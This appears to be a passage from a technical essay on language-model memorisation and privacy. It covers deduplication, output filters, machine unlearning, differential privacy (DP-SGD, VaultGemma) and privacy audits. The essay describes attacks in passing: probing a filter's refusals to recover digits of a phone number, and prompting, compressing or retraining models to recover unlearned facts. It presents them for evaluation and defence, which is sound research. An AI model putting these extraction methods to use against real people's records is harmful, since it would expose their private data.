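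Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found out why deduplication works so well. On average, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If that ratio holds, deleting nine of the ten copies cuts the model's output of the passage by 99.9%. They also found that models copied about twenty times less text after deduplication, but this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because two of the models they tested were also used there.

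The models very rarely generated passages that appeared only once in the training data. Overall, membership inference on these passages was close to guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged one generated passage in a thousand, the best method still identified about 10% of them, compared with up to 60% of heavily repeated passages.

### The Pythia comparison

A later comparison by Nasr and colleagues found almost no benefit from deduplication. It used models from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of research models trained in two versions, one on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a deduplicated copy. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of four of these models and checked the output for 50-token passages copied from the training data.

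| Model | Share of tokens in copied passages | Distinct passages found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

The estimated totals for the two larger models are almost identical, and the deduplicated model produced copied text slightly more often. The Good-Turing method used to estimate these totals gave far too low a figure for GPT-J in a test of this length, so the match is less exact than it looks. The counts of distinct passages don't show a benefit from deduplication either.

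Nasr and colleagues blame coarse deduplication. Biderman and colleagues used MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.87, which removes documents that are nearly the same throughout. If two otherwise different pages of 500 tokens share a 50-token paragraph, their similarity is only about 0.05, so both stay in the training data.

Coarse deduplication can't be the whole explanation, because one of Lee and colleagues' deduplicated versions of C4 also had only whole documents removed, and training on it still cut copying tenfold. C4's creators had already deleted many repeated paragraphs, so duplicate pages may have caused more of the remaining copying there than in the Pile.

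The two versions of Pythia also differed in how many times they were trained on the same data. Biderman and colleagues trained every model on about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion, so the ordinary models did not finish one pass. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so the models that used it were trained on nearly half of it twice. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model generated training passages, so the extra half pass may have cancelled some of the benefit of deduplication. Biderman and colleagues published copies of each model saved throughout training, so researchers could check this by testing the deduplicated model just before its second pass began.

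### Records that appear once

Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of every passage. It would also leave many repeated personal details, because people can state the same fact in different words. If 50 forum posts each introduce a woman's phone number with a different sentence, no two posts share a run of 50 tokens, so deduplication keeps them all and the model trains on her number 50 times.

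Some details are especially easy to memorise because nothing else predicts them. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on invented job applications, each of which included a reference number. When the number followed a simple rule, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could improve their predictions only by memorising which number belonged to which applicant. Mrs Tarrant's phone number is similar, because a model has no rule it could learn to predict it.

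Developers often end training when a model's predictions on unseen text stop improving. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this removed much of the memorisation but helped least with rare details that were hard to predict. They propose splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, then penalising the first model whenever it gives a token much more probability than the second does. On four measures, this brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had not been trained on the records. As with the German hospital reports, these fine-tuning results may not carry over to a record that appears only once in pretraining.

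If a test finds no training text in a model's unprompted output after deduplication, that is good evidence that the model won't keep repeating boilerplate, but much weaker evidence that it won't leak private records. Such a test mostly finds text that was repeated in the training data, and deduplication has already removed the extra copies. A more useful test would report a separate result for passages that appear only once.

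### Output filters

An output filter compares a model's reply with a list of protected text and blocks any match. The developer can add one without retraining the model, and it works well against word-for-word copying. But a filter that blocks any reply sharing 50 consecutive tokens with the training data will miss a copy that differs by one token in every run of 50.

Near copies are common enough for this to matter. When researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of passages it was known to have memorised, near copies made up more than half of its successful completions. In Google's test of Gemma 3, near copies far outnumbered exact ones.

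A stricter filter would block more harmless text. It may still miss a paraphrase or translation that contains Mrs Tarrant's phone number but shares no long run of words with the minutes.

A filter can also reveal the text on its list. If a chatbot will repeat any harmless sentence except those in its training data, a refusal confirms that the sentence was in that data. This could be far more reliable than membership inference methods that rely on small differences in probability. Someone who knew the minutes except for the last two digits of the phone number could try all 100 possibilities and see which one the filter blocked. This works even if the model has memorised nothing, because the information comes from the filter's list.

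Blocking near copies as well makes each refusal less informative, since the filter would block all 100 possibilities. The developer can also limit repeated requests and make a blocked reply look like any other refusal. These precautions make guessing harder, but someone may still be able to work out what is on the list.

Testing a filtered product can easily be circular. If the filter blocks every exact 50-token match with the training data and the test counts only those matches, the test will find nothing however much the model has memorised. The developer has to switch the filter off to find out what the weights contain. A second test, with the filter on and a looser definition of a match, can measure how much memorised text still reaches users.

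### How unlearning works

The most direct way to remove a record's influence on a model is to delete the record from the training data and retrain from scratch. That is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing weights.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable, but it can damage the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable version that penalises unwanted answers relative to a reference model. SimNPO simplifies NPO, and AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the network's internal activations when it processes the unwanted material.

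Researchers often test unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn a few, and compare it with a model trained only on the others. The main score, forget quality, is close to 1 when the two models behave alike on questions about the removed authors. A high score is useful evidence of forgetting, but only for the questions in the test.

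### Where the 84.3% figure comes from

On 1 December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) had announced the work a day earlier. The figure comes from a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*

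The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on all the authors in the TOFU dataset, then used each of four methods to remove two of them. A second model wrote prompts designed to recover the answers and revised the ones that failed. It used eight styles of prompt on 40 questions, which gave 320 responses per method. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

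| Unlearning method | Forget quality with ordinary questions | Responses counted as leaks under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The headline figure is for RMU, which had the weakest score on the ordinary test. SimNPO is a better example of a misleading clean result because its forget quality was nearly perfect, yet three quarters of its responses still counted as leaks.

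The percentages probably include some false alarms. When a person checked ten responses, the automatic decision was right for seven. In one of the other three, the model got both parents' occupations wrong but still scored 0.739. The researchers also give no attack result for a model that was not trained on data about the authors. Such a model could guess some answers, such as that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the paper gives as an example of a successful recovery.

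Other answers would be almost impossible to guess. After unlearning with NPO, for example, the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another invented author's parents had influenced his writing. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary questions can miss information that unlearning was supposed to remove, but without the missing comparison it is hard to say how much they overlook.

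Asking the questions in seven other languages produced a far lower recorded leak rate, 2.95%. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because this test used ordinary questions and a different measure, based on words shared with the correct answer. If they compared foreign-language replies with English answers, the measure would have missed many correct replies. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the effect of unlearning often carries over to closely related languages but can weaken substantially across languages and scripts.

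### Other ways to recover unlearned information

A test that checks only the model's answers can miss information in its token scores, the numbers that determine each token's probability. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using these scores to recover 97% of the postcodes that unlearning had apparently removed from a model. An outsider could use this method only if the developer made the scores or weights available.

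Indirect questions can also recover facts that a model no longer gives when asked directly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts were often easier to recover through questions that required several steps of reasoning. A model that no longer gives Mrs Tarrant's phone number when asked for it by name might still give it when asked how to reach the tenant who wanted to delay her boiler payment. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that people can sometimes infer a removed fact from related facts that remain. For example, if the model still associates Mrs Tarrant with a renal clinic, someone could infer that she is ill even after the statement that she is ill has been removed.

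Routine changes to a model can accidentally undo unlearning. The forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes 2024 experiments in which storing each of an unlearned model's weights in four bits restored a substantial part of the removed knowledge. Developers often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware. If they test only the full version and release the compressed one, they may miss knowledge that compression restored.

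凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models after unlearning meant to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. Some did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the most probable again.

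Many researchers test unlearning by fine-tuning the model again to see whether the information returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so a correct answer does not necessarily show that the old information was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by fine-tuning models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be worked out from the first group. Models whose other abilities were largely intact after unlearning regained at least 88% of their original accuracy.

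Recovery isn't always this successful, as the failed attack on the unlearned Enron email addresses showed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested several methods on four models. On one model, RMU had reduced accuracy almost to chance, but retraining restored about 28 percentage points. Three other unlearned versions, all of Llama-3.1-8B, regained at most about one point, but unlearning had already badly damaged them.

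Newer unlearning methods leave less information recoverable, but they don't remove it all. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports worst-case recovery rates of 28% to 38% across four kinds of attack, compared with 40% to 54% for a version of NPO. Retraining took 820 steps to restore most of the lost performance, up from 290. That makes an attack harder, which may be enough for some products, but more than a quarter of the information remained recoverable.

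*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed information from information that is gone. When researchers can train a small model without the record, they have a better test: they can run the same attacks on both models and check whether the unlearned one answers correctly more often. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that unlearning worked against those attacks, though a different attack could still reveal a difference.

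### When removing one record exposes another

Deleting a record and retraining avoids leftover traces, but it can reduce other people's privacy. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples that were most vulnerable to a privacy attack. Examples that had been safe then became vulnerable to the same attack.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, explains that how strongly a model memorises an example depends partly on the rest of the data. Removing the most unusual examples may make the model rely more on others. The survey also points out that an audit finds the examples easiest to attack, which aren't necessarily the ones the model has memorised most strongly.

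The same thing can happen with personal details. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports that when researchers deleted some email addresses and retrained a language model, other addresses sometimes became extractable. If another Harrow Lane tenant asked a developer to delete her details, the developer could comply and still make Mrs Tarrant's easier to extract. A test of only the deleted record would miss this, so the developer would need to test the remaining records again.

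Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences against memorisation are unlikely to be effective unless the model is trained with a rigorous privacy guarantee. This seems too pessimistic about the total amount of copied text, which deduplication has cut tenfold or more in some models. Their conclusion is fairer when the concern is whether a particular person's record is safe.

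## Differential privacy: a guarantee about the training procedure

Differential privacy is the standard rigorous privacy guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training, and the limit holds for every prompt and every attack, including those not yet invented. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics about groups of people without exposing individuals.

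### The definition

A training procedure M takes a dataset and returns a set of weights. It uses random numbers along the way, so two runs on the same data can return different weights. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here exp(ε) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε.

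The set S can be any group of results that an outsider might hope for, such as all the weights from which a certain attack recovers Mrs Tarrant's phone number. Adding the Harrow Lane minutes to the training data can then raise the chance of producing such weights to at most exp(ε) times what it was, plus δ.

The factor exp(ε) is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Delta allows for rare failures in which the bound set by this factor doesn't hold. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) illustrate this in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* with a procedure that nearly always outputs zero but, with probability δ, outputs something that identifies the whole database. Its ε is zero, so only δ reflects the risk. They suggest typical values of about 0.1 for ε and about 10⁻⁸ for δ, though developers of language models usually accept a larger ε.

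### Two procedures, one set of weights

Suppose a developer already has a file of weights, W, made without the Harrow Lane minutes, and a slightly different file, V. Procedure A ignores its training data and always releases W. Procedure B searches the data for the minutes, then releases W if it finds them and V if it doesn't. Given a dataset that contains the minutes, both procedures release W.

Procedure A is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero, because no record can affect its result. Procedure B is not private at all, because it releases W with probability 1 if the minutes are in the data and 0 if they aren't. The definition would therefore require 1 ≤ exp(ε) × 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1. Anyone who knew the rule could tell from W that the developer had the minutes.

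The two released files are identical, so every test gives the same result for both. No test of a finished model can therefore establish that its training was differentially private. An evaluator needs to know how the developer produced the weights, and a developer's claim about that is hard to check.

The example also shows that a model can be harmless without this guarantee. W doesn't contain Mrs Tarrant's phone number, whichever procedure released it, and Procedure B reveals only that the minutes were in the data.

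Private training also protects the model against later changes that don't use the original data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this rule, called post-processing, under which no such change can weaken the guarantee. The rule covers repeated sampling, compression and fine-tuning on unrelated text, all of which have brought back hidden material in other models. It doesn't cover fine-tuning on a dataset that includes the minutes, or an output filter whose list of blocked passages comes from the training data.

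### How private training works

Developers usually train privately with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each batch of examples, ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of the small changes to the weights that would make those examples more probable. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes the private version as follows.

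1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each example with a small fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. **Clip each gradient.** It calculates a separate gradient g for each example and measures its length, ‖g‖. If the length exceeds a limit C, it shrinks the gradient to that limit by multiplying it by C / ‖g‖. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is, and one of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
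3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every entry of the total. These numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The program then updates the weights.
4. **Account for the total.** Every update could reveal a little about the examples in its batch. The developer calculates the ε and δ for all the updates together.

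Google used this method to train VaultGemma, with 100,000 updates, batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. One sequence could change the total by at most C, while the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.614C. This noise would protect a sequence only weakly if an attacker knew which batch contained it. Much of the privacy comes from uncertainty about the batch, because the 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and any given sequence had only about a one in 25,000 chance of being in a particular batch.

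The noise does less damage to patterns that many examples share. If all the sequences in a batch push a weight in the same direction, their contributions add up and can far exceed the noise. A detail that appears in only one sequence isn't reinforced this way. Private training therefore works best with very large batches, which take a lot of computation.

The calculation in the last step is valid only if the program samples data the way the developer assumes. Ertan and van Dijk point out that most implementations shuffle the data and split it into batches, but report the ε for independent sampling. Shuffling can give a weaker guarantee, so the reported ε may be too low. Google's engineers initially loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches, then switched to a method much closer to independent sampling.

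Ertan and van Dijk also proved a limit on what DP-SGD can achieve with little noise. For one pass through shuffled data in M updates, the noise multiplier must be at least

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

or else the strongest attacker the definition allows can detect a record fairly reliably. With 10,000 updates, the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, such an attacker could decide whether a record was in the data with a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of about 27% each, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, the noise that the limit requires already reduced accuracy substantially. The attacker in the proof sees every noisy update, however, and someone with only the finished model would have much less to work with.

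### The limit on extraction

The definition leads directly to a limit on extraction. Suppose a record contains a random nine-digit account number. An attacker who uses a model trained without that record has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if the record is in one protected sequence, the attacker's chance is at most

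exp(2) × 10⁻⁹ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 133 million. This holds whatever prompts the attacker uses.

The limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess without the record. Someone who knew all but the last two digits of Mrs Tarrant's phone number would have a 1% chance of guessing the rest, and the guarantee would allow that chance to rise to 7.4%. For the same reason, the guarantee protects long secrets much better than it hides membership. A membership attack that wrongly flags 5% of non-members could correctly flag as many as 37% of members.

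The limit also loosens quickly if the secret is in several protected sequences. Let p₀ be the chance of guessing the secret from a model trained without any of them, and pₖ the most the guarantee allows with k of them. Adding the sequences one at a time gives

p₁ = exp(ε) × p₀ + δ

p₂ = exp(ε) × p₁ + δ

and so on. After k steps this becomes

pₖ = exp(kε) × p₀ + δ × (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

This extension of the guarantee to several records is called group privacy. For the nine-digit number and VaultGemma's settings, it gives these limits:

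| Protected sequences containing the secret | Highest possible chance of extraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 820 (about 0.0012) |
| 10 | 1 in 2 |

With 11 sequences the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. The row for seven matters because Google's data mixture repeated some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Google used documents from most sources fewer than three times.

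### Ceilings and actual leaks

These figures are upper limits on how often an attack can succeed. They have to hold for the worst possible dataset and for an attacker who sees every update, so real attacks may succeed far less often.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how large the difference can be. They fine-tuned four open models, each with one or two billion weights, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 canaries containing email addresses or phone numbers. Each canary appeared between one and 50 times. They then ran a prefix test on each canary.

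Without any protection, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B leaked at least half of the canaries that appeared ten times in the training data. With clipping but no noise, leaking that share took 50 repetitions for Llama and 20 for Gemma, so clipping alone did not prevent leaks. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, none of the four models produced any canaries, even those repeated 50 times.

The guarantee can't explain that last result. At those settings, the term containing δ alone exceeds 1 once a secret appears four times, so the theory sets no limit on extraction for a secret that appears 50 times. Private training evidently protected the canaries much better than the guarantee requires. But this evidence again comes from a behavioural test, and only 80 canaries appeared 50 times. Extracting none of them in one run rules out only extraction rates above about 4%.

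### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has one billion weights and was trained on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The prefix test found no reproduced training text in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model. *VaultGemma* notes that the model used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe, so the improvements that reduced memorisation in later Gemma models can't explain its result.

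Private training considerably reduced accuracy. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
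| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This is fair for ARC-Easy, but on HellaSwag VaultGemma scored well below GPT-2, a model from 2019. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

Private training can also make a model less reliable about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and measured what share of their claims the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%. GPT-2 averaged 39.1%, even though the real articles were written after its training data ended. On articles about artificial intelligence,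 VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%, so VaultGemma had learned something from the newer data.

The researchers found that when privately trained models had failed to learn a fact, they often stated something false instead. In models the researchers fine-tuned privately, the noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital, for example, might want private training to protect its patients' records, but it also needs accurate answers about medicines.

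In another experiment, they trained the small version of GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or less it learned none, even after seeing a fact 900 times in all. These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, which averaged over half a million sequences in each update and learned many common facts at an ε of 2. But they show why accuracy suffers, since the noise that hides a private detail also hides a useful fact that appears just as rarely.

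Google has since used private training on larger models, but apparently only for fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights and mentions no privately pretrained model other than VaultGemma. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private training at production scale. VaultGemma may be small partly because, in Google's earlier experiments, the best private model for a given amount of computing was much smaller than the best ordinary one and needed much larger batches.

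### What counts as one record

An ε and a δ mean little without the unit of privacy, which is the amount of data that counts as one record. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The Harrow Lane minutes are about 100 tokens long, so they would usually fit into one sequence along with other short documents. But Google's software could also split a document between two sequences, and then the limit for two sequences would apply to a detail found in both.

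The guarantee is much weaker for information that appears in many places. The 50 forum posts with the woman's phone number would probably fall in about 50 different sequences, and the formula gives no limit for that many. Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, says that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide information that many sequences contain.

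A person can also have many records that each reveal something different. A patient with a chronic illness might have 30 hospital discharge reports. A guarantee for each report would limit what the model could reveal from any one report, but not what it could reveal from all 30 together. User-level privacy solves this by treating everything from one person as a single record, and Google recommends it where developers can clearly match data to users. A hospital or an email provider can feasibly do this matching, but it is much harder for web pages, because somebody else may have written a page about Mrs Tarrant and the page may not give her full name.

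The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used differential privacy. Many developers start with an ordinary pretrained model and fine-tune it privately, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does with a code-completion model. This protects the code used for fine-tuning but not the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

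Private fine-tuning is unlikely to remove what a model has already memorised. When Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, its accuracy on articles from its pretraining data did not change significantly. They measured factual accuracy rather than word-for-word copying, but the result suggests that the noise leaves earlier knowledge mostly intact. If the Harrow Lane minutes were in both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, the guarantee for fine-tuning would not stop the model from leaking what it had learned in pretraining.

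Some preparation happens before private training starts. VaultGemma, for example, uses an existing tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that Google built without differential privacy. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from common strings in its own training text, so it can reveal some of that text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of individual Reddit users.

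### Deduplication before private training

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that combining deduplication with DP-SGD can break the guarantee. The combination seems sensible because deduplication reduces copying in ordinary models.

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. Deduplication can make them differ in many, because the presence of one record may determine whether the program keeps or deletes similar ones. DP-SGD then limits the effect of each remaining record, but one person's record may have affected whether hundreds of others were kept. The developer would report the ε for the deduplicated data, although people contributed their records to the original data.

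The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They arranged the data so that one photograph determined whether 256 others survived deduplication, then trained models privately with and without that photograph. They used the success of a membership attack to calculate the smallest ε the whole process could have had.

| Epsilon calculated for DP-SGD alone | Epsilon of the whole process |
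|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

An ε of 1 allows a record to multiply the chance of a result by up to about 2.7, and an ε of 7.5 raises that limit to about 1,800.

The experiment relied on 256 planted photographs, so it doesn't show how much ordinary deduplication weakens privacy. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has tampered with, and here it did not. The analysis of DP-SGD was correct, but it covered only the data left after deduplication. To give a valid guarantee for the original data, a developer would have to include deduplication in the calculation.

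Google filtered VaultGemma's training data, then stated the privacy guarantee for sequences "after sampling and packing". The guarantee therefore applies to the sequences used in training and doesn't automatically extend to everything Google collected.

### Whether accurate models have to memorise

Better methods might reduce the accuracy lost to private training, but theorists have proved that, for certain tasks, no method can eliminate the loss. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers models that label examples, such as by naming the objects in photographs. He counts an example's label as memorised if leaving the example out of the training data would probably make the model mislabel it.

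Feldman's explanation depends on rare cases. A large collection of bird photographs contains many pictures of common species in ordinary poses, and some kinds of picture that appear only once. A few of those are flukes that will never recur. Others will appear again among new photographs, so memorising their labels will help. A learner can't distinguish the two from a single example of each, so to do well on the useful ones it has to memorise the flukes too.

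The effect is large if rare kinds make up much of the data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and each kind's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are each the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15% when there are ten labels.

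A differentially private learner with a small ε can't memorise individual labels in this way. Feldman cites private image classifiers from 2017 that read house numbers correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the same models without privacy. His theory predicts that accuracy will drop most for groups that rarely appear in the data. A hospital's differentially private model might do well on common illnesses but poorly on rare ones.

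*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that some tasks require an accurate learner to memorise nearly all of a training example, which is more worrying than memorising only its label. In one of these tasks, each example is a string of random bits, except that examples of the same kind share fixed values at certain positions. The learner must recognise new examples of each kind. If it has seen only one example of a kind, it can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to retain nearly all of them.

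They measured this with mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. For a dataset X of n examples with d bits each, a model M, and the rules P that generated the data, every learner with close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The model must carry information about a constant fraction of the whole dataset, even for someone who already knows the rules. Most of that information is useless for the task. Differential privacy limits how much of this information the model can carry, so a sufficiently private learner can't reach the best accuracy on these tasks.

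It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The proofs assume that learning about one kind of example gives no information about the others, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. But a model trained on thousands of meeting minutes can predict much of what another set will look like. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well the results carry over to more typical datasets. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker could extract the stored information in practice, although Brown and colleagues did recover examples from simple networks trained on artificial data.

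More examples of the same kind can reduce how much a learner needs to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied how this amount changes with the number of examples, n. For clusters of normally distributed points, it is at least proportional to d/n, so having ten examples instead of one cuts the minimum to about a tenth. For the task with fixed bits, the amount falls roughly fourfold with each extra example. This helps with kinds of text that a developer can collect more of, but some kinds will always appear only once.

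Memorisation may also have benefits that these theorems don't cover. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases.

The results of Brown and colleagues depend on the learner being unable to tell useful details from irrelevant ones. A developer can sometimes make that distinction for the learner. Mrs Tarrant's phone number doesn't help a model learn English, so removing phone numbers before training should reduce accuracy very little. Finding and removing every sentence that reveals she is ill would be much harder.

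## Checking a privacy claim: theoretical limits and audits

If a company says it trained a model with an ε of 2, outsiders can't confirm this from the finished model, because a private procedure and a leaky one can produce identical weights. They might do better if they could run the whole training procedure as often as they liked on data they chose, but even then a full check is usually impossible in practice. An audit takes much less work, but it can only show that a claim is false.

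### Verifying is at least as hard as breaking

Gilbert and McMillan analysed a verifier who submits a dataset to a procedure and gets back one random result. For a language model, each of these queries is an entire training run, and the result is a set of weights. The verifier can repeat this many times and must then give a verdict:

- If the procedure is as private as claimed, the verifier must accept it with probability at least 2/3.
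- If the procedure misses the claim by more than a margin α, the verifier must reject it with probability at least 2/3.

For a claim about ε and δ, the margin is how far the true δ exceeds the claimed δ when ε is held fixed.

The first theorem compares checking a privacy claim with breaking privacy, which here means working out which of two datasets that differ by a single record produced a batch of results. If a verifier needs r runs on each dataset, then for every procedure that falls short of the claimed privacy by more than α, there are two such datasets that an attacker can tell apart from only r results.

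The proof starts with one of these procedures and the pair of datasets, D and D′, on which its privacy is worst. An attacker receives r results, either all from D or all from D′.

1. The attacker runs the procedure r times on D.
2. The attacker gives the verifier both the unknown batch and the new one.
3. If the unknown batch came from D, both batches have the same source. A procedure that behaves identically with and without a record is perfectly private, so the verifier should accept.
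4. If the unknown batch came from D′, the two batches show the procedure at its worst, so the verifier should reject.

The verdict is enough to identify the dataset correctly at least two-thirds of the time, so verifying a claim takes at least as many runs as breaking a procedure that violates it. A procedure that narrowly violates a strict claim leaks so little that an attacker would need results from a huge number of runs to break it, so the verifier would too. The theorem holds even if the company supplies a full description of the procedure, as long as the verifier can't simply trust that description.

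### The cost of checking delta

If the company claims a δ of zero, which is known as pure differential privacy, no finite number of runs is enough. The difficulty comes from results that almost never occur. Suppose two procedures nearly always release ordinary weights and very rarely release one particular strange file:

| Procedure | Chance of the strange file with the Harrow Lane minutes | Chance without them | Epsilon |
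|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.7 |
| Not private | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion | 21.4 |

A verifier who ran each procedure a million times would almost certainly see only ordinary weights from both. A trillion runs would reveal the difference, but the designer of the second procedure could have made the strange file even rarer.

A positive δ excuses results this rare, so a finite test exists, but it is expensive. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by α takes about 1/α² trials, because the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. To check a claimed δ, the verifier needs a margin of about δ itself, so the cost is roughly

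number of training runs per dataset ≈ 1/δ²

Checking a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require 10¹⁶ training runs, which would take more than 300 million years even for a toy model that trained in one second. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would require about 8 × 10¹⁹ runs.

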